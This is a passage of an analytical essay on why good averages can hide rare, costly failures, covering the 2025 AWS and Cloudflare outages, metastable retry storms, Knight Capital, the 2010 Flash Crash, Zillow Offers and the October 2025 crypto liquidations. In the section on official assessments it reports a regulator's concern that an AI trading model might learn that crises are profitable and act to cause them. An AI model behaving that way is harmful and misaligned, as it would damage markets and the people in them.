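Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. One of its services, DynamoDB, is a database where many other AWS services keep their own records. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical internet addresses.

AWS automates the upkeep of these addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components: a Planner, which regularly produces a new plan of addresses, and an Enactor, which puts the plan into effect. Three independent copies of the Enactor run in separate locations so that the system can survive the loss of one. On the night of 19 October, two of them interfered with each other in the company's Northern Virginia region:

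1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor B started to delete plans that were many generations old.
4. Enactor A's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. Enactor B deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update.

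New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause within an hour and manually restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. All customers could connect again by 2:40, so the original fault lasted 2 hours and 52 minutes.

By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Servers that were already running kept running. But the software that manages EC2's physical machines must hold a "lease" on each machine, which depends on a check through DynamoDB every few minutes. Over two and a half hours, many leases expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the managing computers,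 which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28.

EC2 could now launch servers again, but the network settings for new servers had piled up too, so some servers started without a working connection. As a result, the health checks for AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, repeatedly rejected healthy equipment and then accepted it again. The extra checking overloaded the health-check system, and an automatic safeguard took still more capacity out of service. Engineers turned the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m.

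According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 hours and 32 minutes after it began. Some customers of Redshift, its data-analysis service, were affected until 4:05 the next morning. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports more than 15 hours of disruption, measured from outside AWS, and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. AWS's summary does not estimate the financial cost. The automation it describes does not use machine learning.

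Even the support centre, where customers report problems, was inaccessible for almost three hours. It had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass its account-data system if requests to that system failed. But the system returned invalid answers instead, which locked out legitimate users.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. A machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to have come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its entire network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

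Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) traces the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see information about some underlying tables as well as the main ones. The query that built the feature file did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 in the software that read it. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, though going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple the count.) The software had no way to handle this error and crashed.

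Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the errors came and went. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. The company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time.

Customers on the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software received error pages. On the older version, traffic still flowed, but every request got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away many people. Engineers replaced the bad file with an earlier one and restarted the software, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. Then a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the dashboard customers use to manage their sites. All services were working again at 17:06.

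Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019 but published no estimate of the cost. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which seems inconsistent with the post-mortem's timeline of roughly three hours. A second outage, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

This is the only one of the four incidents that involved machine learning, and the model's predictions did not cause it. A fixed list of features would have been safer, but the model would have become worse at detecting bots as they changed. Learned components often need frequent updates, and each update risks sending a bad file everywhere at once.

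### Rare triggers, shared components and backlogs

The NATS, AWS and Cloudflare failures all began with a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions occur together. Southwest fits this pattern less well, because a big storm is not an obscure combination of conditions and its software hit a known kind of limit. In all four cases, though, success under ordinary conditions revealed little about how the system would behave under the conditions that made it fail.

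Companies often guard against failures by running several copies of a component. If each of two copies fails independently one day in 1,000, both fail on the same day only one day in a million. But if a bad file arrives one day in 1,000 and makes both copies fail, the second copy gives no protection against it. Cloudflare's machines all over the world received the same file. AWS's three Enactors protected it against the loss of a location, but the fault arose because two of them were working at once.

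Repairing the fault did not end the disruption.

| Incident | Time to repair the original fault | Time until the disruption ended |
|---|---|---|
| UK air traffic control | up to 3.5 hours | several days for airline schedules |
| AWS | 2 hours 52 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes, and 28 hours for some Redshift customers |
| Cloudflare | about 3 hours | 5 hours 46 minutes |

The delay comes from work that accumulates during the failure. In an earlier, unrelated failure in August 2023, NATS could process only about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with about 800 in a normal busy period, according to The Stack's *It's all gone absolutely NATS at British airports*. If 800 plans an hour kept arriving, the backlog would grow by about 740 an hour.

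After the repair, the system has to handle new work as well as the backlog, so only its spare capacity reduces the backlog. Suppose a system stops completely for D hours and normally uses a fraction *u* of its capacity. If all the work waits, clearing the backlog takes

D × *u* / (1 − *u*) hours.

After a one-hour stoppage, a system that normally runs at 50% of capacity needs one more hour to catch up. At 80% it needs four hours, and at 95% it needs 19. Spare capacity looks wasteful on an ordinary day, but a company that removes it to lower its average costs will recover more slowly. Airlines also can't simply run missed flights later, because the aircraft and crew were due to operate other flights that day.

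### Overload that continues after its cause is gone

The formula assumes that a backlog does not create new work. If it does, the system may never catch up. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary problem overloads a system and the overload sustains itself after the problem has gone.

The standard example is a retry storm. When a program sends a request and gets no answer in time, it usually sends the request again. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another task cuts its capacity to 600, so requests start to time out, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying. The service stays overloaded even though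 customer demand is still the 700 requests a second that it handled easily before.

Retries are popular because they work well on ordinary days. If 1% of requests fail at random, one retry lowers the failure rate to 0.01% and adds only 1% to the load. If the service is so overloaded that every request fails, the same rule doubles the load. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, warns that a team that watches only its day-to-day error rate may conclude that more retries always help, when they also make the system more likely to collapse. Retries therefore improve the average and worsen the tail, as in System B, even without machine learning.

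Retries also multiply when a request passes through several services. If each of three services tries the next one up to three times, one customer request can become 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3) to the last service in the chain. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) simulated such systems 100 times per configuration. When failures were correlated, standard retry rules cut the success rate by a quarter. A rule that limited retries based on how well the system was performing avoided the loss.

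AWS's lease problem, which the company calls "congestive collapse", had the same structure. An example with invented numbers shows why it could not clear by itself. Suppose a computer can process 1,000 lease requests a minute, and a request expires if it waits more than five minutes. If 4,000 requests are queued, all of them succeed within four minutes. If 20,000 are queued, the first 5,000 succeed and the other 15,000 expire. If the computer still processes the expired requests, their replacements wait behind them for 15 minutes and expire too. This can go on indefinitely, with the computer fully busy but without completing any request in time. Emptying the queue and admitting 4,000 requests at a time would complete all 20,000 in 20 minutes. The engineers did roughly this by restarting computers and limiting incoming work.

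Cloudflare's login backlog also involved retries, but extra capacity cleared it in under an hour. The main Cloudflare failure was not metastable, because the bad file remained until engineers replaced it. Judging by the preliminary report, the NATS failure was not metastable either. Southwest's failure resembles a metastable one, because the disruption outlasted the storm and ended only when the airline cut its schedule.

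Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures. These figures cover only outages serious enough to be publicly reported, so they do not measure how common metastable failures are overall. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes them as rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages, a pattern one would expect of a tail event.

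*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes the prevailing classification of these failures, which has four types. The initial shock can add work or reduce capacity, and so can the effect that sustains the overload. In the retry storm above, the shock reduces capacity, and the retries sustain the overload by adding work.

Engineers can now recognise and reproduce these failures, but they still struggle to predict them, as *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a paper published by Amazon, acknowledges. One approach is to work out which combinations of queue size, arrival rate, service speed and retry rule make a collapse possible, as *Formal Analysis* does for retry storms. In one of its simulations, a server's queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had fallen, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

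### Why yearly availability looks good anyway

Availability is the share of time for which a service works, and companies usually report it as an average over a month or a year. A year has 525,600 minutes. The AWS event lasted 872 minutes, so even if a service had been completely down throughout, its availability for the year would have been

1 − 872 / 525,600 = 99.83%,

provided nothing else went wrong. A service that failed for 2 minutes and 23 seconds every day would have the same figure. Customers of that service might hardly notice, or might retry and succeed. But a hospital or a payment company that can manage for an hour without its systems would get through every one of the short failures and not the long one.

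The average also doesn't show whether customers lose service at the same time. If 1,000 companies each lose 872 minutes, the average is the same whether their outages happen on different days or all at once. When the outages happen on different days, most of the companies can turn to one another for help or alternative supplies, but in a simultaneous outage those alternatives may be down too.

NATS publishes a different average with the same weakness. Its *Annual Report & Accounts 2026* (2026) gives an average delay of 7.8 seconds per flight across 2.54 million flights in the year to March 2026. That year included a radar failure that disrupted air travel in July 2025. If another 2,000 flights had each arrived three hours late, the average would have risen by only about 8.5 seconds. Cancelled flights would normally not raise it, because they have no arrival delay to count.

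## What do losses from automated trading and pricing show?

An automated trading or pricing system can quickly lose hundreds of millions of dollars because it repeats one mistake across thousands of transactions. Its trades can also move the market, and other programs then react to the new prices.

Four cases from 2010 to 2025 had different causes: a botched software update, a selling program that ignored prices, house-price forecasts that erred in the same direction, and margin rules that forced traders to sell in a falling market. Machine learning played a clear part only in the house-price case.

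### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old code on one server. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the sequence of events that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it investigated. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

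The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.
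4. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
5. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted.
6. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

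In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others.

The unwanted positions went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no program enforced the limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. Senior staff saw them building up as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic loss limits for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it had the technical ability to build the missing safeguard.

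Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without considering whether others could send bad orders. The loss in August 2012 was about 60 times as large, so the first loss was a poor guide to how large the next could be.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Such a check would have cost very little, although the need for it is easier to see in hindsight. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) describes as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. The trading loss was much larger and left Knight short of required capital. If a firm fails, it cannot recover its losses through profits on later, ordinary days.

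### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's loss came from one faulty program. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, programs that were apparently working as designed reacted to one another. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, jointly investigated the flash crash of 6 May 2010. They released their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises their account. A trader sold 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index to protect an existing investment in shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to Can Turtles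 Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

Linking sales to volume makes sense on most days, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands each minute, and the program sells 900 a minute and needs 83 minutes to finish. If fast traders then start reselling contracts to one another, volume might rise to 40,000 a minute. The program would now sell 3,600 a minute and finish in 21 minutes, even if no more investors wanted to hold the contracts than before.

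According to the official account, the large sale first used up the available buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, then also sold aggressively and pushed prices down further.

Academics have mainly questioned how much of the crash one large sale can explain. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that order flow had become increasingly "toxic" in the hours before the crash, meaning that market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, were likely to lose money to better-informed traders and so had reason to withdraw. On this view, the market was already fragile when the sale began. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed the evidence and found that the toxicity measure peaked only after the crash.

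Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) studied individual trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. If so, their programs could have added to the selling without malfunctioning, by following the same rules as on previous days in a market that had too few buyers.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. It closed this business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021. Unlike the two market crises, this failure took months, and the losses came from prices that were wrong by only a few per cent.

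Zillow's published estimate of a home's value, the Zestimate, came from a neural network. RISMedia, a property news outlet, reports that from February 2021 the Zestimate served as the initial cash offer for about 900,000 eligible homes. Its median error across the country was 6.9%, so half of its estimates were within 6.9% of the sale price. A median does not show how large the other errors are or whether they point in the same direction. (Bank regulators had a similar concern about percentiles when they replaced value at risk with expected shortfall.)

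To make money, Zillow also had to predict prices three to six months ahead. Chief executive Rich Barton told investors on Zillow's (2021) earnings call that the company had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home. It gained an average of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton acknowledged that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions by much more than the company had modelled as possible.

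In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow (2021) cut the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It also announced plans to lay off about a quarter of its staff.

Zillow's final write-downs were smaller than it had feared, at $93 million for the fourth quarter, according to its shareholder letter. Zillow (2022) gives the two-quarter total as $405 million, though the quarterly figures add up to $397 million. Homes sold in the fourth quarter lost an average of $24,738 each before interest. For all of 2021, Zillow (2022) reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million in its Homes segment. That loss includes running costs and the cost of closing the business, so bad price forecasts do not account for all of it.

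### Errors that share a direction

A company that buys thousands of homes can survive large pricing errors if they are independent, because overpayments and underpayments mostly cancel out. Errors that share a cause, such as an unexpected turn in the housing market, add up.

Suppose a company buys 10,000 homes for $400,000 each, close to Zillow's average sale price in late 2021. Its forecasts are right on average, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, or $40,000 per home. The median error is then about 6.7%, similar to the Zestimate's. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

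$40,000 × √10,000 = $4 million,

which is only 0.1% of the $4 billion that the company has spent.

Now suppose all the homes sell for 5% less than in the first case because the market has cooled. The company loses about $20,000 per home, or $200 million in total, and buying more homes increases the loss. The median error rises only from 6.7% to about 7.6%, so a manager watching the median would see a slightly less accurate model, even though the expected loss had risen from zero to 50 times the earlier standard deviation.

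Independent and clustered slow jobs under System B differ in the same way, but in time rather than money. Data from many homes can also give false confidence. Ten thousand sales in one rising market provide plenty of evidence about how bathrooms and floor space affect prices, but only one example of how the market behaved.

### Sellers who accept the wrong offers

A second problem arises even if the model's offers are right on average, because sellers choose which ones to accept. An owner may know about a leaking roof or a noisy neighbour that the model doesn't account for. Owners are keen to accept offers above their home's value and tend to refuse offers below it, which economists call adverse selection.

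Suppose a company makes 100 offers for homes that are worth $400,000 each. Half of the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so the average error is zero. Ten owners accept, of whom eight have offers that are too high and two have offers that are too low. The company overpays by

(8 × $20,000 − 2 × $20,000) / 10 = $12,000 per home,

or 3% of the value. A test of the model on all 100 homes would not reveal this loss. Zillow faced this kind of selection on a large scale, since only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to the company.

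Lower offers do not fully solve the problem, because they drive away more owners of good homes. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult*, studied companies that buy and resell homes in this way. The companies earned their lowest returns on homes that were hard to price, and bought none of the hardest quarter. They also paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, which gave them a small margin for error.

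Adverse selection gets worse when homes sell quickly. An owner who can find an ordinary buyer within weeks has little reason to accept a discount for a fast sale, unless the offer is too generous. Buchak and colleagues simulated a market in which a typical home sells in about 30 days. About 80% of the homes their simulated company bought after judging them to be in good condition were actually low quality. In June 2021, the median home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier.

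The two problems can reinforce each other. If a model's estimates are slow to adjust when prices stop rising, the company's offers become too high everywhere, and more owners accept them. The company therefore buys the most homes when its errors are most expensive. Buchak and colleagues argue that Zillow should have bought fewer homes in these conditions, as its competitors apparently did. They decline to speculate about why it expanded instead.

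### How far Zillow's model was to blame

Zillow's investors gave one explanation in a lawsuit. According to *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), they claim that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. Zillow had based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts. Under the project, it allegedly added further increases, called overlays, to many offers. Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2022) puts these increases at 4% to 8% above what the algorithm recommended.

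On a $400,000 home, that would add $16,000 to $32,000 to the price. The average loss of $24,738 in the fourth quarter falls within this range, but that doesn't prove the overlays caused the loss, because it also includes renovation, holding and selling costs. If the allegation is true, a more accurate model would not have saved the business, since managers were deliberately paying more than the model advised.

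No court has decided whether the claims are true. The Supreme Court's *No. 25-1365* (2026) records that on 5 October 2026 the court refused to hear Zillow's appeal. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial will begin in September 2027.

### The forced crypto sales of 10 October 2025

Zillow could stop buying homes once it recognised its losses, but traders who had borrowed to bet on cryptocurrencies in October 2025 often could not decide when to close their positions, because the exchanges' programs closed them automatically.

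Many of them held perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset and never expire. A trader puts up a deposit, called margin, that is much smaller than the position. For example, a $10,000 deposit might support a $100,000 position in Bitcoin. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange sells the position before the loss gets that large, which is called liquidation. On ordinary days, this rule prevents one trader's losses from falling on the exchange or other customers.

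According to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, President Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports triggered the crash on 10 October. Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from about $122,600 to $104,800, enough to wipe out the trader in the example. A smaller token, ATOM, briefly dropped from $4 to $0.001 on Binance, a large crypto exchange.

Forced sales amplify a fall because they push the price down and so trigger more forced sales. Suppose every $100 of forced sales leads to another $80. An initial $100 million then grows to

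$100 million / (1 − 0.8) = $500 million.

If every $100 of selling leads to another $95, an initial $100 million of sales grows to a total of $2 billion. How much further selling each sale causes depends on how many buyers are waiting near the current price. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that the volume of Bitcoin orders at the best available prices fell by more than 90% on major exchanges on the day of the crash, so a similar sale would have moved the price much further than usual. Some trading screens also froze, which prevented traders from adding money or closing positions themselves.

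Prices may have shown little warning of the crypto crash of October 2025. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven crypto crashes. Before five of them, prices showed a statistical pattern that can signal growing instability, but the pattern was absent before the October crash.

Price feeds could also trigger liquidations. Some traders used a token called USDe, designed to stay at about $1, as their deposit. Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* reports that the token's price on Binance moved away from $1, which put more pressure on accounts that relied on it. Suppose a trader must keep a $10,000 deposit and has posted tokens worth $12,000. If the exchange's price feed marks the tokens down by 20%, the deposit is worth only $9,600, and the exchange may liquidate the trader even if the original bet has lost nothing. It is unclear how much of the total fall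 came from this effect.

If a forced sale raises too little to cover a trader's losses, the exchange first draws on an insurance fund. As a last resort, it can close the positions of winning traders under a rule it has published in advance. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that this process, known as auto-deleveraging, makes the winning traders bear the remaining losses. It can also hurt cautious traders, because someone who owns Bitcoin and has bet against it as protection may lose that protection during a crash.

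*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that about $2.05 billion of positions on Hyperliquid, an exchange with public records, went through auto-deleveraging, most of them within five minutes. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), this safeguard took $704.6 million from winning traders, while the shortfall was $304.5 million. The paper describes the amount taken as eight times what was necessary, but it is only about 2.3 times the shortfall.

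### How much traders lost

The total for positions that exchanges closed by force on 10 October is much less certain than Knight's or Zillow's losses. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging*, Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* and CryptoSlate's *Weekend 'Crypto Black Friday' liquidation cascade* give very different figures.

| Source | Forced liquidations | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Metrics | more than $5 billion | one day |
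| Amberdata | $9.89 billion | 14 hours, with $6.93 billion in 40 minutes |
| CryptoSlate | $19 billion to $20 billion | 24 hours |

Even the lowest figure is about 17 times the recent daily average. The best-known figure, $19 billion, could be too low. Proof of Talk reports that the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, called it a lower bound in April 2026 because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. This limit makes the data least complete during a crash, when liquidations are most frequent.

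Differences in reporting also distort comparisons between exchanges. CryptoSlate counted more than $10 billion of liquidations on Hyperliquid and about $2.4 billion on Binance, whereas Coin Metrics lists Binance among the exchanges with the largest totals. Researchers can reconstruct events on Hyperliquid from public records, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out, but not those on Binance. According to *Where does the criticality live* (2026), Binance no longer publishes files of individual liquidations.

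These totals add up the full size of the positions rather than the money lost, and traders had not put up most of that amount themselves. A trader who puts up $10,000 for a $100,000 position can add $100,000 to the count but normally loses no more than $10,000. In Cryptonews' *$19B Crypto Liquidations Didn't Mean $19B in Losses*, one analyst assumes that positions were about ten times as large as deposits and estimates the real loss at between $1 billion and several billion. This estimate is rough, but the $19 billion total is clearly not comparable to Knight's $460 million loss.

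### Official assessments of AI in trading

Official warnings about AI describe mechanisms like those in the 2010 and 2025 crashes. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, which could amplify the shock. The committee also considered whether a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. These are projections about future systems rather than evidence of losses AI has already caused.

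The harm in the two crashes and at Knight came largely from simpler automation: a fixed selling rate, a fixed margin rule and a forgotten piece of code. This makes the warning about similar behaviour plausible, because programs do not need to be intelligent to sell at the same time. These cases don't show that AI will make such events more common. Firms that use the same model may make the same mistakes, but a wider variety of models could make their trading less alike.

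Regulators may also find it hard to tell when AI has contributed to a loss. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance and lacked important data. A shortage of recorded AI losses is therefore only weak evidence that such losses have not happened.

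## When is a good average enough?

Knight Capital lost its money in one morning, and Zillow's house-buying business lost its money on thousands of homes over several months. Both losses belong to a general argument against relying on averages, which is that an average-case guarantee protects people from harm only if five conditions hold:

1. The measured loss tracks the harm.
2. The inputs keep the distribution that produced the average.
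3. Errors are independent enough to cancel out.
4. The operator survives long enough to collect the average.
5. Gains to some people may offset losses to others.

Each condition has failed in practice, but some are stricter than others.

### The right loss on the right inputs

If a measure leaves out part of the harm, a low average guarantees nothing about the missing part. NATS's average delay per flight, for example, normally leaves out cancellations, so cancelling a flight that would have arrived five hours late lowers the average. One three-hour delay also adds as much to the average as 180 one-minute delays, although only the three-hour delay is likely to make a passenger miss a connection.

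Even a well-chosen average can become useless when the inputs change. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, trained two standard models on data from 2015 to predict whether a person was using healthcare services. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply on data from 2016 to 2018. They also cite a sepsis model from the software company Epic, used at hundreds of US hospitals, which a study found to perform "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed. Part of that gap may have arisen because the original test overstated the model's performance, rather than because the patients changed.

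Some systems can absorb more change than others. Namkoong and colleagues define a system's stability as the smallest change in the distribution of costs that raises the expected cost to an unacceptable level *y*:

stability = min { D(Q, P) : expected cost under Q ≥ *y* }.

Here P is the present distribution, Q is a changed one, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart they are. For System B, a natural choice of *y* is 10 seconds, the time System A takes. B's jobs last either 6 or 1,000 seconds, so only the share of slow jobs can change. B loses its advantage when that share rises from one in 1,000 to about four in 1,000, which gives a stability of 0.0026. A system with the same mean whose running times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one second would have a stability of about 4.5, more than 1,700 times as high.

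The inputs can therefore change a great deal without harm, provided cases with large losses do not become more common. However, the measure covers only changes in how often known outcomes occur. If new data made some of B's jobs last a week, the divergence would be infinite and the measure would not reflect the danger.

### Independence and survival

Independence matters less than it may seem. The expected total of many losses is the sum of their means, whether or not the losses are related. Correlation affects how far the actual total can stray from that sum. If each loss has a standard deviation of *s* and every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average of *n* losses is

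*s* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If *n* losses each have standard deviation *s* and are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their average shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If each pair has a correlation of only 1%, it never falls below *s*/10, so the average of a million losses is about as unpredictable as the average of 100 independent ones. Zillow's forecasts erred in the same direction across thousands of homes, so its volume protected it much less than it would have if the errors had been independent.

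A company that can absorb a loss can wait for better years, but Knight's loss left it without enough capital to keep trading. A gamble's expected value can grow even as the chance of surviving it shrinks. For example, an investor's stake might have a 99% chance of growing by 5% in each period and a 1% chance of being lost entirely. Its expected value then grows by a factor of 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395, or about 4%, each period.

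| Periods | Chance of surviving | Expected value, as a multiple of the stake | Value if the investor survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 48 | 132 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 258 million | 39 billion |

From the 69th period on, the investor is more likely than not to have lost everything. The expected value keeps rising because a shrinking group of survivors holds ever larger fortunes.

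An investor can avoid this by sharing the risk. If 1,000 investors face independent risks and divide the results equally after every period, about ten stakes disappear each time, but the pool still grows by about 4%, give or take a third of a percentage point. Pooling doesn't help if one event wipes out all 1,000 stakes together.

Holding money back also works. Risking 79% of wealth in each period, the share that gives the fastest long-run growth, lowers an investor's expected wealth after 100 periods from 48 to 22 times the original stake, but raises the median from zero to 9.7 times the stake.

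Taleb describes decision theory as "getting out of trouble and ensuring survival". That suits a lone investor who stakes everything each time, but it is too strong for the pool, which can safely aim for the highest average.

### Gains and losses for different people

An average combines everyone's results, so it can be good even when a few people lose a lot and many gain a little. In the crypto crash of October 2025, for example, auto-deleveraging made winning traders pay for other traders' losses. Those traders had at least some chance to learn the rule in advance, but a pedestrian hit by a company's car has no agreement with that company.

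A good average can be enough if the people harmed are compensated. Suppose a new system saves a company's million customers $10 each but costs one of them $5 million. The average customer gains $5. The company could collect part of the savings, repay the victim in full and leave everyone better off. Without that payment, the average gain is still $5, but one customer may be bankrupt.

### Counting catastrophes at their full cost

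Defenders of averages have a good answer to much of this argument, which is that a correct expected loss already counts every catastrophe in full, weighted by its probability. If a disaster outweighs all the gains of a system with a good average, somebody measured the wrong thing or got the probability wrong.

Suppose a second of running time is worth one cent and a slow job causes an outage costing $5,000. Over 1,000 jobs, System B saves about $40 on the fast jobs and causes one outage on average. The company can see that B is far worse than A in dollars without a special rule about tails. It can include changes in the inputs in the same calculation if it can put a probability on them.

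The defenders can also point out that every option carries some risk of catastrophe. Human drivers kill people, and traditional query optimisers sometimes choose terrible plans. A rule against any possible catastrophe would forbid every option, so people choosing between them have to weigh probabilities.

One reply is that nobody knows the true expected cost. Rare losses are missing from most samples: in a trial of 500 jobs, B has a 61% chance of showing no slow job at all and an average of exactly 6 seconds. Heavy tails make this worse. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, describes a fire insurer that fixes the cause of each fire as it occurs. This soon eliminates 95% of fires, but the insurer's expected loss is still infinite because the largest fires remain. (The essay's own figures do not quite work. A $5 million claim once a year and a $25 million claim once a decade imply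 a tail that thins out fast enough for a finite mean.)

A reader replied that no insurer can owe more than the value of everything it covers, perhaps $10 billion, so the mean must be finite. That is correct, but the mean is still hard to estimate. If the chance of a monthly claim above *x* million dollars is 1/√*x*, for *x* of at least 1, then the mean monthly claim with a ceiling of *C* million dollars is (2√*C* − 1) million dollars. The mean therefore depends mainly on the ceiling, which the insurer has probably never reached. A ceiling of $100 million gives a mean of $19 million a month, and a ceiling of $10 billion gives $199 million.

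This reply is strong in practice, but the problem it raises is ignorance of the costs and probabilities rather than averaging. That problem goes away once the operator knows them, and it affects any other method that uses probabilities.

The objection about ruin holds even when the odds are known exactly. In the investor's gamble, the 48-fold expected gain is exact and correctly counts ruin as zero dollars, yet few people would stake their life savings on it 100 times in a row. Defenders of averaging can answer that dollars are the wrong scale. Economists often use a utility function, which values each extra dollar less as a person gets richer. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, for example, the best average comes from risking only 79% of one's wealth. This defends averaging in principle but not in practice, because A/B tests and regret guarantees rarely use such a scale.

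Fairness remains a problem even when every loss is known exactly. A sum of losses is the same whoever bears them, so a company cannot use it to decide whether it may impose a loss on one person to benefit others. Defenders of averages can give extra weight to the worst-off, but the result is no longer a plain average of harm. The fairness objection is weakest when everyone faces a similar risk and the new system lowers it for all of them. Each person then has reason to accept the system in advance, even though some will later be harmed.

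### Waymo and the cost of caution

Fear of rare failures can do harm if it blocks a system that would reduce total injuries. Waymo's driverless taxis are a good test case because they have an excellent average record but some rare, alarming failures.

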